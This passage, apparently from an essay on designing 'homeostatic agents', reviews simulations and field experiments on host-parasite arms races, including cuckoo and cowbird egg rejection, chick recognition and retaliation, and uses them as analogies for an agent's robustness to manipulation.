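The first two results are similar, which suggests that repeated damage to particular parts matters most. But parasites produced strong robustness more often than the toxin did, and the robustness they produced was more likely to last.

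In 40% of the simulations, the hosts never escaped their parasites. More harmful parasites made escape less likely, because they killed off new types of host before these could spread. Hosts that escaped very harmful parasites tended to end up more robust than those that had faced milder ones.

Exact copies of a protein gave no protection, since a parasite that disabled the original also disabled the copies. A copy helped only once it had changed enough to escape the attack. A second thermostat sensor placed next to the first would fail in the same way, because the tenant's ice would cool both.

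Some of the robustness came from spare proteins and some from the way the network was connected. To see which would last, Salathé and Soyer evolved hosts from 34 simulations for another 2,000 generations without parasites. In 11 cases, they lost their robustness completely. Spare proteins did nothing useful once the parasites had gone, so mutations could delete them without harm. Robust connections lasted better because the network needed them to produce its normal response.

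The simulation assumed that parasites could not attack the receptor, which receives the signal, or the effector, which produces the response, because hosts in the model would have had no way to escape. Its results therefore support adding backups for the steps between sensing and acting. They don't show how to defend against a false reading at the sensor, which is the attack that critics of homeostatic agents worry about most.

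### Sensitive points that move

A host can also keep changing what the parasite has to imitate. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (Shin and MacCarthy, 2015) simulated this with parasites that did better the more they resembled their hosts, and hosts that did better the less they resembled the parasites. Each host and parasite had ten genes that switched one another on and off, and the final pattern of gene activity determined the individual's appearance.

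Under strong selection, hosts and parasites both evolved to switch between one pattern and its exact opposite. When the parasites matched the hosts, the hosts switched, and then the parasites followed. After about 1,000 generations, a mutation had roughly an 8% chance of causing a complete switch.

The sensitive points were spread throughout the network, although Shin and MacCarthy had expected that a few genes might control the switch. After a mutation at one of these points, that point usually stopped being sensitive and another appeared elsewhere. Before long, an individual's sensitive points overlapped with its ancestor's little more than expected by chance.

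This suggests that a list of an evolving host's sensitive points would soon be out of date. But in the simulation, these are the points where the host's own mutations change its appearance, not the points that parasites attack. The parasites also became as good at switching as the hosts, so neither side stayed ahead for long. The ability to change had a drawback too, because when Shin and MacCarthy disturbed the genes' starting activity, the final pattern deviated more than it had before the arms race began.

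### Feedback as a defence and a target

Every regulatory loop relies on negative feedback, which corrects deviations by pushing the other way. Del Giudice counts this as a defence because it resists a parasite's attempts to raise or lower a signal. But the correction depends on the system's measurement of that signal, so a parasite can also exploit the loop by distorting the measurement.

Both effects appear in the model of the room with the thermostat. Suppose that a hormone keeps nine tenths of its distance from the setpoint at each step, and the body corrects by k times the gap it reads. A steady push of d and a false reading of b together move the hormone away from its setpoint by

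(d − kb) / (0.1 + k)

The table shows the size of the deviation caused by each attack alone and by a push that switches between +1 and −1 at every step.

| Strength of correction (k) | Steady push of 1 | False reading of 1 | Push alternating between +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 10 |

Stronger feedback almost eliminates the effect of the steady push, but it makes the false reading more effective. Very strong feedback also overcorrects when the push changes rapidly, so the correction at one step increases the error at the next. The best strength therefore depends on which attack the parasite can carry out most easily.

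Where the feedback acts also matters. Asgari and Tate (2024), in *How the Structure of Signaling Regulation Evolves*, simulated immune networks that could evolve one regulator to reduce the receptor's activity and another to reduce the final response. Feedback on the final response evolved under almost all the conditions they tried. Feedback on the receptor did not evolve while the receptor and the pathogen were evolving against each other, but it evolved in nine runs out of ten when Asgari and Tate made the receptor detect the pathogen reliably and let the signalling proteins break down over time. Regulating the receptor seems to be worthwhile only when it detects the pathogen reliably.

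Unreliable detection can also push hosts away from defences that wait for a trigger. *Coevolutionary feedback elevates constitutive immune defence* (Kamiya, Oña and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulation in which a specialized receptor recognized a parasite if at least six of ten features matched. As parasites became more varied and harder to detect, hosts came to rely more on defences that were always on. This did not happen when parasites evolved to resist the defence that killed them instead of the receptor that detected them. Hosts then tended to tolerate infection, because keeping an ineffective defence always on did not help them.

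This supports part of the case against homeostatic agents. An agent that acts only when it detects a problem gives an adversary a reason to attack the detector. But constant defence uses a lot of energy. Martin and Tate (2023), in *Pleiotropy promotes the evolution of inducible immune responses*, note that the human immune system can use more than 15% of the body's resting energy even when there is no infection. In their simulations, most hosts evolved mostly constant defences, although hosts that responded on demand were fitter. Constant defence may have become common because it was easier to evolve, so its prevalence doesn't prove that it was the better design.

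If an attack is common enough, a host could adjust its setpoint in advance. Del Giudice imagines an animal that almost always carries a parasite that raises its serotonin. Evolution could lower the animal's own serotonin level so that the parasite's effect brings it up to normal. An uninfected animal would then have too little serotonin, and a parasite that raised the level further would regain its advantage.

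### New parts as new targets

Each defence in Del Giudice's scheme adds something that a parasite can attack. A second chemical signal needs its own receptor, which can fail or respond to a forgery. A mechanism that detects manipulation can be deceived, and if it shuts down suspicious signals, a parasite could trick it into shutting down a healthy one. The *Lasius* queen exploits a colony's defences in much the same way.

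Connecting several systems through a shared hub makes them easier to coordinate, but it also gives parasites a valuable target. Del Giudice suggests that this is why parasites often interfere with dopamine, serotonin and other chemicals that affect many behaviours at once. If the systems were separate, a parasite would have to attack each one, but the host would find it harder to stop feeding when it needed to flee.

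Martin and Tate (2024), in *Pleiotropy alleviates the fitness costs associated with resource allocation trade-offs*, found that sharing a component between networks can nevertheless be safer. They simulated hosts with one network for growth and one for immunity. In some hosts, each network had its own effector, and in others the two networks shared one. After the two types had evolved separately, Martin and Tate put 250 of each together. The hosts with the shared effector outcompeted the others because they were harder for parasites to manipulate. However, the parasites interfered with the signalling proteins that led to the effector, not with the effector itself, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they could attack the shared part directly.

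Adding parts to a host doesn't always increase its losses to parasites. In Salathé and Soyer's simulation, larger networks gave parasites more proteins to attack, but losing any one protein did less damage. An extra part makes a host safer if it reduces the harm from existing attacks by more than it adds through new ones. This is most likely when the part does its job differently from those it supports, so that one attack can't disable them all.

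## Experiments on how hosts recognize and reject brood parasites

A reed warbler that is feeding a cuckoo chick has already lost its own brood, so its best chance to defend itself is earlier, by driving away the adult cuckoo or throwing out the cuckoo's egg. A few other host species abandon the chick. A host with any of these defences sometimes misses a parasite and sometimes attacks or discards something harmless. A host that discards its own eggs too often does worse than one with no defence.

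### Attacks on adult parasites

Reed warblers attack a cuckoo that comes near the nest but mob a hawk only from a safe distance. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, reports that the warblers stop attacking cuckoos once their young have left the nest and are no longer at risk. Species unsuitable as hosts, such as those that nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, show little aggression towards a stuffed cuckoo. This suggests that the attacks evolved as a defence against parasites.

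The female cuckoo lays in the late afternoon, when the warblers are more likely to be away, and needs less than ten seconds to remove one of their eggs and lay her own, so they have little time to act. Cuckoos also look like sparrowhawks, according to *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection*, so a warbler that attacks on sight may be attacking a hawk.

The cuckoo finch parasitizes the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler. The female cuckoo finch looks much like a female bishop, a harmless member of the weaver family. *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird* describes an experiment in which researchers showed 51 pairs of prinias a model of a female cuckoo finch, a female bishop or a male bishop, and then swapped one of their eggs for another prinia's. They concluded that the prinias' defences are generalized, so bishops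 can trigger them too. The prinias don't have to tell female cuckoo finches from female bishops, but they waste some effort on bishops.

### Egg signatures

Hosts learn what their own eggs look like and reject those that differ too much, and many cuckoos have evolved eggs that resemble the host's. An egg that exaggerates some features of the host's egg may be more effective than an exact copy. Davies mentions experiments in which herring gulls preferred a model egg that was slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own, an example of a supernormal stimulus. Cuckoo eggs tend to differ from host eggs in the same two ways.

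In some host species, each female lays eggs with her own signature of colour and markings, so a parasite cannot match every female's eggs. Spottiswoode and Stevens tested this defence by giving tawny-flanked prinias eggs from other prinias' nests. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* reports that the prinias rejected 63 of 125 foreign eggs. They were more likely to reject an egg if its colour or the size or distribution of its markings differed from those of their own eggs. Differences in colour and pattern explained only about 27% of the variation in the birds' responses.

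The prinias detected half of the foreign eggs even though these were real prinia eggs, and no parasite could imitate the species better. *When perfection isn't enough* finds that African cuckoos, which parasitize fork-tailed drongos, lay near-perfect copies of drongo eggs in general, yet the drongos' signatures are still a highly effective defence.

Signal detection theory predicts that a host that reacts to smaller differences will catch more foreign eggs but also discard more of its own. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, found that one host, the zitting cisticola, does better on both counts. They swapped eggs at 355 nests of prinias and three related species in Zambia, including this one. Zitting cisticola eggs come in six distinct types: blue or white, with pale speckles, dark speckles or pale blotches.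 The cisticolas rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs of a different type from their own and accepted 35 of 38 of the same type. Only one bird in the 90 trials rejected an egg of its own.

Prinia eggs vary continuously, while zitting cisticola eggs fall into six separate types. Dixit and colleagues estimate that prinias would accept about 35% of real cuckoo finch eggs and zitting cisticolas only 15%. A cisticola that accepts every egg of its own type never discards its own eggs, and if the six types are equally common, a foreign egg has a one-in-six chance of matching. This estimate assumes that cuckoo finches choose nests at random. A cuckoo finch that inspected nests and laid only where her egg matched would get round the defence.

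Dixit and colleagues studied only four species, so they can't rule out that some other difference between the species explains their results. The egg types also may not last. If parasites imitate the existing types, a female whose eggs fall between two of them has an advantage, and her descendants could gradually make the types less distinct.

The LessWrong critic's list of weaknesses would be of little use against zitting cisticolas, because a parasite that knew all six types of egg still wouldn't know which type a particular nest contained.

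### When rejecting an egg pays

A host's acceptance threshold determines how often it makes each kind of mistake. Suppose that one host's threshold lets it catch 70% of foreign eggs but makes it wrongly reject 10% of its own clutches, and that either mistake loses it a whole brood. If cuckoos parasitize a proportion p of nests, rejection pays when

0.7p > 0.1(1 − p)

The left side is the share of broods the host saves, and the right side is the share it destroys by mistake. The two are equal when p is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. The table compares this host with one that accepts every egg.

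| Nests parasitized | Broods lost by accepting every egg | Broods lost to parasites despite rejection | Broods lost by wrongly rejecting own eggs | Total lost by rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 11% |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 3.75% | 8.75% | 12.5% |
| 16.6% | 16.6% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 13.3% |

The last row uses the rate that Tian and colleagues give for Oriental reed warblers at the site of their barn swallow experiment. This host would do better to reject at that rate but to accept at 5%, even though accepting would let cuckoos exploit it more than three times as often.

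Davies gives a similar calculation based on field measurements of European reed warblers, for cuckoo eggs that resemble the warblers' own. An unparasitized nest has four eggs, and a pair that accepts everything keeps all four if there is no cuckoo and loses them all if there is. A pair that tries to reject picks the wrong egg 30% of the time. When it picks the right one, it also cracks half an egg of its own on average. This leaves it with an average of 1.75 eggs in parasitized nests and 3.6 in the others, so rejection pays when

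1.75p > 0.4(1 − p)

or when cuckoos parasitize more than about 19% of nests. By this measure even 16.6% would be too low, though the Oriental reed warbler is a different species and may make fewer mistakes.

The warblers' behaviour broadly fits. Cuckoos parasitized 22% of nests at Davies's study sites in 1985, 9% the next year and about 6% across Britain. The warblers accepted 97% of model eggs that resembled their own, but rejection rose to 56% when researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. As cuckoos became scarcer at one site over the following decade, the share of nests where warblers rejected poorly matching eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting to the risk.

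A host should also tighten its threshold as the risk of parasitism rises. Suppose a stricter rule catches 90% of foreign eggs but wrongly rejects 25% of the host's own clutches. Compared with the original rule, it catches 20 percentage points more foreign eggs and wrongly rejects 15 points more of the host's own clutches, so it is worth adopting only if the chance of parasitism is above 0.15/0.35, or 43%. Few populations face a rate that high, but an individual bird might have good evidence that a cuckoo has visited its nest.

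In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether grey bushchats in China are more likely to reject an egg after finding a foreign one in their nest. Bushchats lay blue eggs, and only 1 of 18 birds rejected a blue model egg. A second group of 11 birds first received a plain white egg, which they all threw out, and 6 of them then rejected the blue model too. Part of the difference may be because the second group received the blue egg later in incubation, when they had had longer to learn what their own eggs look like. Other hosts seem less flexible. In azure-winged magpies, seasonal changes in the risk of parasitism did not explain egg rejection.

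A host that accepts a foreign egg may still have noticed it. In *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filmed 96 female Daurian redstarts after adding a model cuckoo egg to each nest. Within two hours, 70 of the females had pecked at the egg. The researchers took pecking as a sign of recognition because redstarts never pecked at their own eggs. Females that inspected the nest more often and for longer were more likely to peck the model egg but no more likely to eventually remove it, and six that had pecked it kept it. The paper also cites earlier work in which every redstart that recognized a foreign egg threw it out when the risk of parasitism was high, but only half did when there was no risk. Keeping the egg is reasonable when no cuckoos are about, because an odd-looking egg is then probably the bird's own.

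Some hosts can recognize a foreign egg but can't easily remove it. Small-billed hosts of cowbirds, a group of American brood parasites, struggle to remove the cowbird's thick-shelled egg, so they have to accept it or desert the nest. Deserting can be the worse choice if nest sites are scarce, food is running out as the season ends, or the host could raise some of its own young alongside the cowbird.

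### Learning to recognize chicks

Hosts that can spot a badly matched egg will still feed a common cuckoo chick that grows to six times their own weight. *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (Lotem, 1993) offers an explanation. Birds learn to recognize their eggs from experience, but if a pair learned to recognize its chicks the same way and its first brood was a cuckoo, it would reject its own young from then on.

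For example, suppose that a pair raises four young from each brood that cuckoos leave alone and none from the rest, and that cuckoos parasitize 20% of broods. A pair that feeds any chick raises an average of

3 × 0.8 × 4 = 9.6

young from three broods. A pair that learns from its first brood has a 20% chance of learning the wrong chick and never raising any young. Otherwise it raises four young from the first brood and an average of 3.2 from each of the next two, so its overall average is

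0.8 × (4 + 3.2 + 3.2) = 8.32

The second pair's one advantage is that it can abandon any later cuckoo chick and start a replacement brood. But the cuckoo chick has already thrown out the pair's eggs, so the pair can gain only the replacement. To make up the difference, the average replacement brood would have to produce more than four young, which is more than an ordinary brood produces. This is true for any rate of parasitism and any number of later broods, because the risk and the benefit of learning grow in proportion.

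Learning to recognize eggs is safer because a parasitized clutch usually contains some of the host's own eggs. A young bird that learns from such a clutch will accept both kinds in future, so it no longer rejects the parasite's eggs but still raises its own young. The same applies to chicks if the parasite grows up alongside the host's brood, and parasitic chicks are indeed more likely to resemble host chicks in those species.

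Experiments on American coots, which often lay in one another's nests, show that the danger Lotem describes is real. Coots judge later chicks by the first to hatch. When researchers arranged for a stranger's chick to hatch first, the parents discriminated against their own young. This mistake is unlikely in the wild, since coots seldom lay in another coot's nest until it already contains eggs.

A host can also limit its losses without recognizing the chick. Some reed warblers desert a cuckoo chick before it can fly. The chick's appearance can't be what makes them leave, because reed warblers accept any strange chick that researchers put in the nest. A limit on how long they will feed one brood would produce the same behavior, and it would be as easy to build into a homeostatic agent as into a maximizing one.

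### Passwords for chicks

Superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds, reject cuckoo chicks. They sometimes abandon a nest that contains only one chick, because a cuckoo chick is left alone in the nest after it pushes out the rest of the brood. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner showed in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (2003) that when cuckoos get past a host's defences against eggs, a new stage of the arms race can begin in which hosts reject the chicks. According to *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield’s Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010), the cuckoo chicks have since evolved to resemble fairy-wren chicks.

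Fairy-wrens also have a test that doesn't depend on appearance. Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues reported in 2012 that fairy-wren embryos learn a call and use it when they beg after hatching. The parents use the call to decide whether to feed or abandon the brood. The finding also appears in a later study, *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk*.

Lotem's objection doesn't apply to a password, because the standard exists before any chick hatches and a cuckoo can't replace it. A cuckoo might inherit a call that resembles fairy-wrens' calls in general, but not one that depends on what an embryo heard in a particular nest.

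A cuckoo embryo in the same nest can presumably hear the password too, so the defence can work only if the cuckoo learns it less well, perhaps because it hatches sooner. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks can also change their calls in response to their hosts' reactions, so a parent that waited too long to decide might give the chick time to find the right call.

### Retaliation by cowbirds

Throwing out a parasite's egg can also provoke the parasite. In *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, Hoover and Robinson (2007) studied this in prothonotary warblers in Illinois, which accept the eggs of brown-headed cowbirds and can raise some of their own young alongside the cowbird chick. The researchers put nest boxes on greased poles to keep out other predators, removed the cowbird eggs from some nests themselves, and controlled whether cowbirds could get in.

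| Treatment | Nests | Proportion wrecked |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds could return | 46 | 56% |
| Never parasitized, cowbirds could enter | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird egg left in place, cowbirds could return | 32 | 6% |
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds then shut out | 16 | 0% |
| Cowbirds always shut out | 16 | 0% |

Warblers that kept the cowbird egg raised about two and a half times as many young from the nest as those that lost it and remained exposed to cowbirds. The cowbirds seem to have benefited too. When warblers nested again after an attack, cowbirds parasitized 85% of the new nests, compared with 36% of other nests in the area over the same period.

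Cowbirds almost certainly wrecked the nests, since no nest was destroyed when they couldn't get in. It is less certain that they were retaliating, because they also destroyed a fifth of the nests that had never contained a cowbird egg. They probably did this to make the owners start again, which would give the cowbirds another chance to lay, a tactic biologists call farming. Farming might even explain much of the 56%, because a cowbird had found every nest from which the researchers took an egg, while cowbirds may never have found many of the unparasitized nests. The motive makes little difference to the warblers, since they lose the brood either way.

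Retaliation doesn't seem to be universal. *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) examined records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia, where researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. Nests from which cowbird eggs were removed were more likely to produce young juncos, and did about as well as unparasitized nests. The researchers had not planned the removals as an experiment and had no comparison group of nests from which they took a junco egg instead. But disturbance from removing eggs should have made those nests do worse.

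The juncos also had little reason to give in to a threat. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept a cowbird egg produced any young juncos, so a cowbird that wrecked a nest would have destroyed very little. Davies makes the same point about hosts of the common cuckoo, which raise none of their own young if they accept the egg and so lose nothing by rejecting it.

Critics of the retaliation hypothesis have objected that wrecking a nest can't bring back the parasite's lost egg. In response, *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* presents a model in which hosts change their behaviour after an attack and accept the next egg, which benefits the parasite's later young. This may explain why Turner and colleagues found no sign of retaliation, since juncos have always accepted cowbird eggs and cowbirds had only been in the area since the 1960s.

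Where retaliation is common, a maximizing bird would give in too, just as the maximizing victim of an extorter does best by cooperating. Giving in therefore doesn't depend on having a setpoint. Accepting eggs when only 5% of nests are parasitized doesn't depend on one either, because a bird that maximized its number of young would do the same if its eyesight were no better.

Some hosts do follow a bad policy. Davies cites calculations that many cowbird hosts would raise more young if they rejected eggs that look nothing like their own. One likely reason they don't is that they have met cowbirds too recently to have evolved a defence. But accepting a parasite can be the better policy, so a warbler feeding a cuckoo isn't by itself proof of a design flaw. To prove one, a critic would have to find a rule the bird could follow that would lose it fewer young, after allowing for the bird's mistakes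 and the parasite's response.

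## Long-term and comparative records of how arms races end

A parasite may take decades to respond to a new defence, so most field studies are too short to show which side gains in the end. The best evidence comes from egg collections that span decades and from birds introduced to places where their parasites don't live.

### Prinias and cuckoo finches over fifty years

J. F. R. Colebrook-Robjent collected eggs in southern Zambia from 1969 to 2002, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2012) compares 128 tawny-flanked prinia eggs and 30 cuckoo finch eggs from his collection with 304 prinia eggs and 58 cuckoo finch eggs from the same area in 2007–2009. Measured with a model of bird vision and adjusted for sample size, the range of egg colours had grown almost fourfold in both species. Olive prinia eggs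 had become much more common, and the most common cuckoo finch egg colour had changed from red to blue.

Biologists expect this when rarity protects a host. When a prinia lays eggs of an unusual colour, few cuckoo finches can match them, so her daughters do well and the colour spreads. Cuckoo finches that happen to lay the same colour then do well too, and the advantage shifts to prinias that lay some other colour.

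Spottiswoode and Stevens also compared eggs across the two periods. Old prinia eggs matched old cuckoo finch eggs more closely than they matched new ones. New prinia eggs matched new cuckoo finch eggs slightly better than they matched old ones, but this difference usually disappeared when the sample sizes were equal. Host and parasite eggs from the same period matched more closely in the old sample than in the new one, so the prinias may be diversifying faster than the cuckoo finches can follow.

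The contest over egg markings has been more even. Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, scored the complexity of the patterns on 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns, and prinias use the difference to reject foreign eggs. Greater complexity therefore helps cuckoo finches match their hosts' eggs and helps prinias keep theirs distinct. Complexity rose by about 16% between the eggs laid before 2003 and those laid after 2011, and the increase did not differ significantly between the species. An algorithm using only complexity assigned 72% of the old eggs and 70% of the recent ones to the right species, compared with 50% expected by chance. Cuckoo finch eggs had changed quickly but still differed from prinia eggs in complexity by about as much as before,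 although the estimates leave room for a small improvement in the match.

Neither study was an experiment, so something other than the arms race could have changed both species' eggs. Predators are an unlikely cause, because the main ones at the site are snakes, which rely mostly on smell and heat.

EarthSky's *Outwitting deadbeat cuckoo finch parents* quotes Stevens as saying that the rattling cisticola, another host in the area, appears to have beaten the cuckoo finch, which no longer parasitizes it.

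### Weavers without cuckoos

The village weaver, an African songbird, rejects the eggs of the diederik cuckoo, which mimic its own. People took weavers from West Africa to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola more than two centuries ago, and from southern Africa to Mauritius in 1886. Neither island has a parasite whose eggs mimic the weaver's. In *Persistence of Egg Recognition in the Absence of Cuckoo Brood Parasitism*, Lahti (2006) estimates that the weavers had lived for over 100 generations on Hispaniola and about 60 on Mauritius. Lahti gave birds in all four places eggs from other weavers in their own population. The table covers the eggs that differed visibly from the host's.

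| Population | Egg-mimicking cuckoo present | Foreign eggs rejected | Eggs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gambia | Yes | 55% | 38 |
| Hispaniola | No | 15% | 20 |
| South Africa | Yes | 65% | 42 |
| Mauritius | No | 55% | 32 |

The drop on Hispaniola is statistically significant, while the one on Mauritius could be chance. But the island weavers' eggs had also changed in ways that made a foreign egg harder to spot. Different females' eggs had become more alike, and eggs within a clutch had become less alike. Lahti therefore brought South African eggs to Mauritius and painted some of the test eggs on Hispaniola, using colours that included two common in Africa but absent from the island. For a given difference in appearance, the island birds were as likely to reject an egg as African birds were, so they had kept their ability to recognise foreign eggs.

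One likely reason is that a weaver puts pigment on every egg she lays but uses her rejection rule only when an egg looks wrong. A defence that is rarely used may reduce her fitness too little for natural selection to remove it. *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* reports a similar pattern in another cuckoo host that breeds where there are no brood parasites.

Hispaniola's weavers also show how easily researchers can misjudge a host's defences. The weavers rejected 15% of dissimilar eggs in tests between 1974 and 1982, and 68% in 1998. The increase looked like a rapid recovery after the arrival of shiny cowbirds, which *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism* (2008) dates to the 1970s. But Lahti got both results from a single set of experiments. The weavers rejected 15% of eggs when "dissimilar" meant that one egg had spots and the other didn't,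 and 64% when it meant that the eggs differed in both colour and spotting. How exploitable a host seems therefore depends heavily on the attack that researchers try.

### Cuckoos that split

A parasite that has to resemble its host's young can't easily match two host species at once. In northern Queensland, the little bronze-cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of two small songbirds, the large-billed gerygone and the fairy gerygone. Bronze-cuckoo hosts have evolved the ability to throw out odd-looking chicks. Langmore, Grealy and colleagues (2024), in *What's that in my nest?*, extracted DNA from the shells of museum eggs and found that the cuckoos have divided into two subspecies, each with chicks that look like its host's. Both hosts live in the same area, so distance can't explain the split.

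The common cuckoo has not split into separate species, although its females belong to lines that specialize in different hosts. Davies cites observations from Japan that a single male mates with females from several of these lines, which would keep them one species.

In *Coevolution with hosts underpins speciation in brood-parasitic cuckoos*, Langmore, Grealy and colleagues find that the cuckoo lineages most harmful to their hosts split into new species more often than milder parasites and cuckoos that raise their own young. Medina and Langmore had earlier found little consistent evidence that brood parasites diversify faster than other birds. They compared whole groups of parasites with non-parasites, so they may have missed a difference between harmful and milder parasites.

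The split does not help the hosts, because their rejection of chicks has made each line of cuckoos better at imitating one particular host. However, a specialist also has fewer alternatives if that host improves its defences.

### Cuckoos that may help crows

Great spotted cuckoo chicks grow up alongside their hosts' young instead of pushing them out. Science News' *A parasitic cuckoo can be a good thing* describes a study of 741 carrion crow nests in northern Spain over 16 years. Once the eggs had hatched, 76% of nests with a cuckoo chick produced at least one young crow, against 54% of the others. But the successful nests with a cuckoo produced fewer crows, 2.07 on average instead of 2.56. The average number of young crows per hatched nest was therefore

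with a cuckoo: 0.764 × 2.073 = 1.58

without a cuckoo: 0.538 × 2.564 = 1.38

This difference could easily be chance, so the safest reading is that the cuckoos did the crows no measurable harm overall.

The researchers also moved newly hatched cuckoos between nests. Only 31% of nests that lost their cuckoo succeeded, compared with 61% of those that kept it. Adding a cuckoo to an unparasitized nest raised the success rate from 38% to 71%. The researchers attribute this to a foul-smelling fluid that cuckoo chicks release when grabbed. In one test, eight of nine cats ate all their plain chicken, while only one of eight took a bite of chicken treated with the fluid.

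In *Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect*, Soler, de Neve and colleagues (2017) looked for the same benefit in southern Spain. They followed 736 magpie nests and 120 crow nests and found no sign that cuckoo chicks protected either species. They suggest that the northern crows may simply have defended a nest harder when it held a fast-growing, noisy chick.

In reply, Canestrari, Bolopo and colleagues (2017), in *Formal comment to Soler et al*, point out that predators took only 7 of 66 southern crow nests after hatching, too few to reveal a protective effect. The main predator of magpie nests there is the carrion crow, which the fluid repels least. They add that harder nest defence would still count as a benefit from the cuckoo. In their own reanalysis, however, nests with a cuckoo did better only in years when more than about 65% of nests failed.

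The northern result is plausible but local, and later research didn't support a similar claim about giant cowbirds, whose chicks once seemed to help their hosts by picking botfly larvae off the other nestlings. If the crow result holds, a cuckoo chick that would harm its crow hosts in a safe year helps them in a dangerous one.

### Why hosts can stay behind

Some hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own. National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes “meh”* describes how the Jacobin cuckoo lays a white egg in the nests of bulbuls, whose own eggs are speckled and half the size. The cuckoo lays in about one bulbul nest in five, and the bulbuls raise the chick.

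Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, offer a general reason why one side may fall behind, which they call the life-dinner principle. A rabbit runs for its life, but the fox chasing it runs only for its dinner, so natural selection for speed is stronger in rabbits. In brood parasitism, the parasite usually has more at stake in each encounter. If a host throws out a cuckoo's egg, the young cuckoo dies, whereas a host that raises a cuckoo can often breed again.

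The rare-enemy effect is a separate reason. Every living cuckoo was raised by a host that failed to reject it, but many hosts never meet a cuckoo, so a host with poor defences may still raise its own young.

A made-up example shows how much each effect matters. Suppose that hosts accept half of all cuckoo eggs and that a mutation in the cuckoo raises this to 60%. Cuckoos with the mutation then leave 20% more young. Next, a mutation in the host brings acceptance back to 50%. If cuckoos parasitize 5% of nests and a host that accepts an egg loses its whole brood, hosts with the mutation raise their average output from 0.97 to 0.975 of a full brood, a gain of about 0.5%. The table gives the host's gain under other conditions.

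| Nests parasitized | Host's gain if it loses the whole season's output | Host's gain if it recovers half by breeding again |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 25% | 7.1% |

When cuckoos parasitize 5% of nests, the host's gain is much smaller than the cuckoo's 20%, mostly because parasitism is rare. The chance to breed again roughly halves the host's already tiny gain. If cuckoos parasitized every nest and hosts couldn't breed again, the host would have more to gain than the cuckoo.

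In *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, McLean, Herberstein and Kokko describe the two effects as a tug of war. The prey has its life at stake, but it may seldom meet any one kind of predator. A cuckoo's host has less at stake than the cuckoo and also meets its enemy less often, so both effects favor the cuckoo.

Even so, hosts don't always fall behind. Cuckoo finches try to parasitize at least 19% of prinia nests, and the prinias have kept up with them for half a century. Neither effect depends on a setpoint. If cuckoos were just as rare, natural selection would be just as slow to improve the eyesight of a bird that maximized its number of young.

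### Lag and equilibrium

Biologists have two main explanations for why some hosts accept parasites. Under evolutionary lag, rejecting parasites would leave the host with more young, but the mutation that makes rejection possible hasn't appeared or hasn't spread. Under evolutionary equilibrium, rejection would lose the host at least as many young as it saved, for example because the host sometimes rejects its own eggs by mistake. Davies thinks acceptance in nature is probably a mixture of both.

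The difference matters here because only lag implies that the host could be following a better rule. Telling the two apart requires measuring what hosts lose by rejecting eggs. In *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues (2016) examine eggs that vanish from nests without a parasite. These losses set an upper limit on how often hosts mistakenly reject their own eggs, since eggs can also vanish for other reasons.

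Lahti's weavers show how the reasoning works. Eggs went missing from only 2 of 45 nests where Lahti had marked the eggs but added no foreign one. Suppose that both cases were mistakes, that each mistake loses a whole brood and that a weaver catches half of all foreign eggs. If cuckoos parasitize a proportion p of nests, rejecting pays when

0.5p > 0.044(1 − p)

or when p is above about 8%. This probably overstates the harm, because a bird that discards one egg usually has others. If weavers accepted every egg where cuckoos parasitized 20% of nests, mistakes of this kind couldn't explain it, and lag would be the better guess.

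Red-winged blackbirds are a clearer case of lag, because they will incubate a clutch parasitized by cowbirds even when they have no eggs of their own in it to lose by deserting.

The carrion crow may fit both explanations. In southern Spain, Soler and colleagues report an average of 1.6 young crows from parasitized nests and 3.1 from unparasitized ones. Cuckoos parasitized 28.5% of nests, so accepting their eggs loses the crows about 0.43 young per nest on average (0.285 × 1.5). The smaller magpie rejects cuckoo eggs, so crows are probably strong enough to do it too, and their acceptance looks like lag. In northern Spain, cuckoos did no measurable harm, so lag isn't needed to explain why crows accept their eggs.

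Where there is lag, critics of homeostatic agents are right that the host is following a poor rule. But the better rule can be very simple. A blackbird that deserted any clutch without an egg of its own would still act on a trigger and then stop, like any other homeostatic agent.

### The missing comparison group

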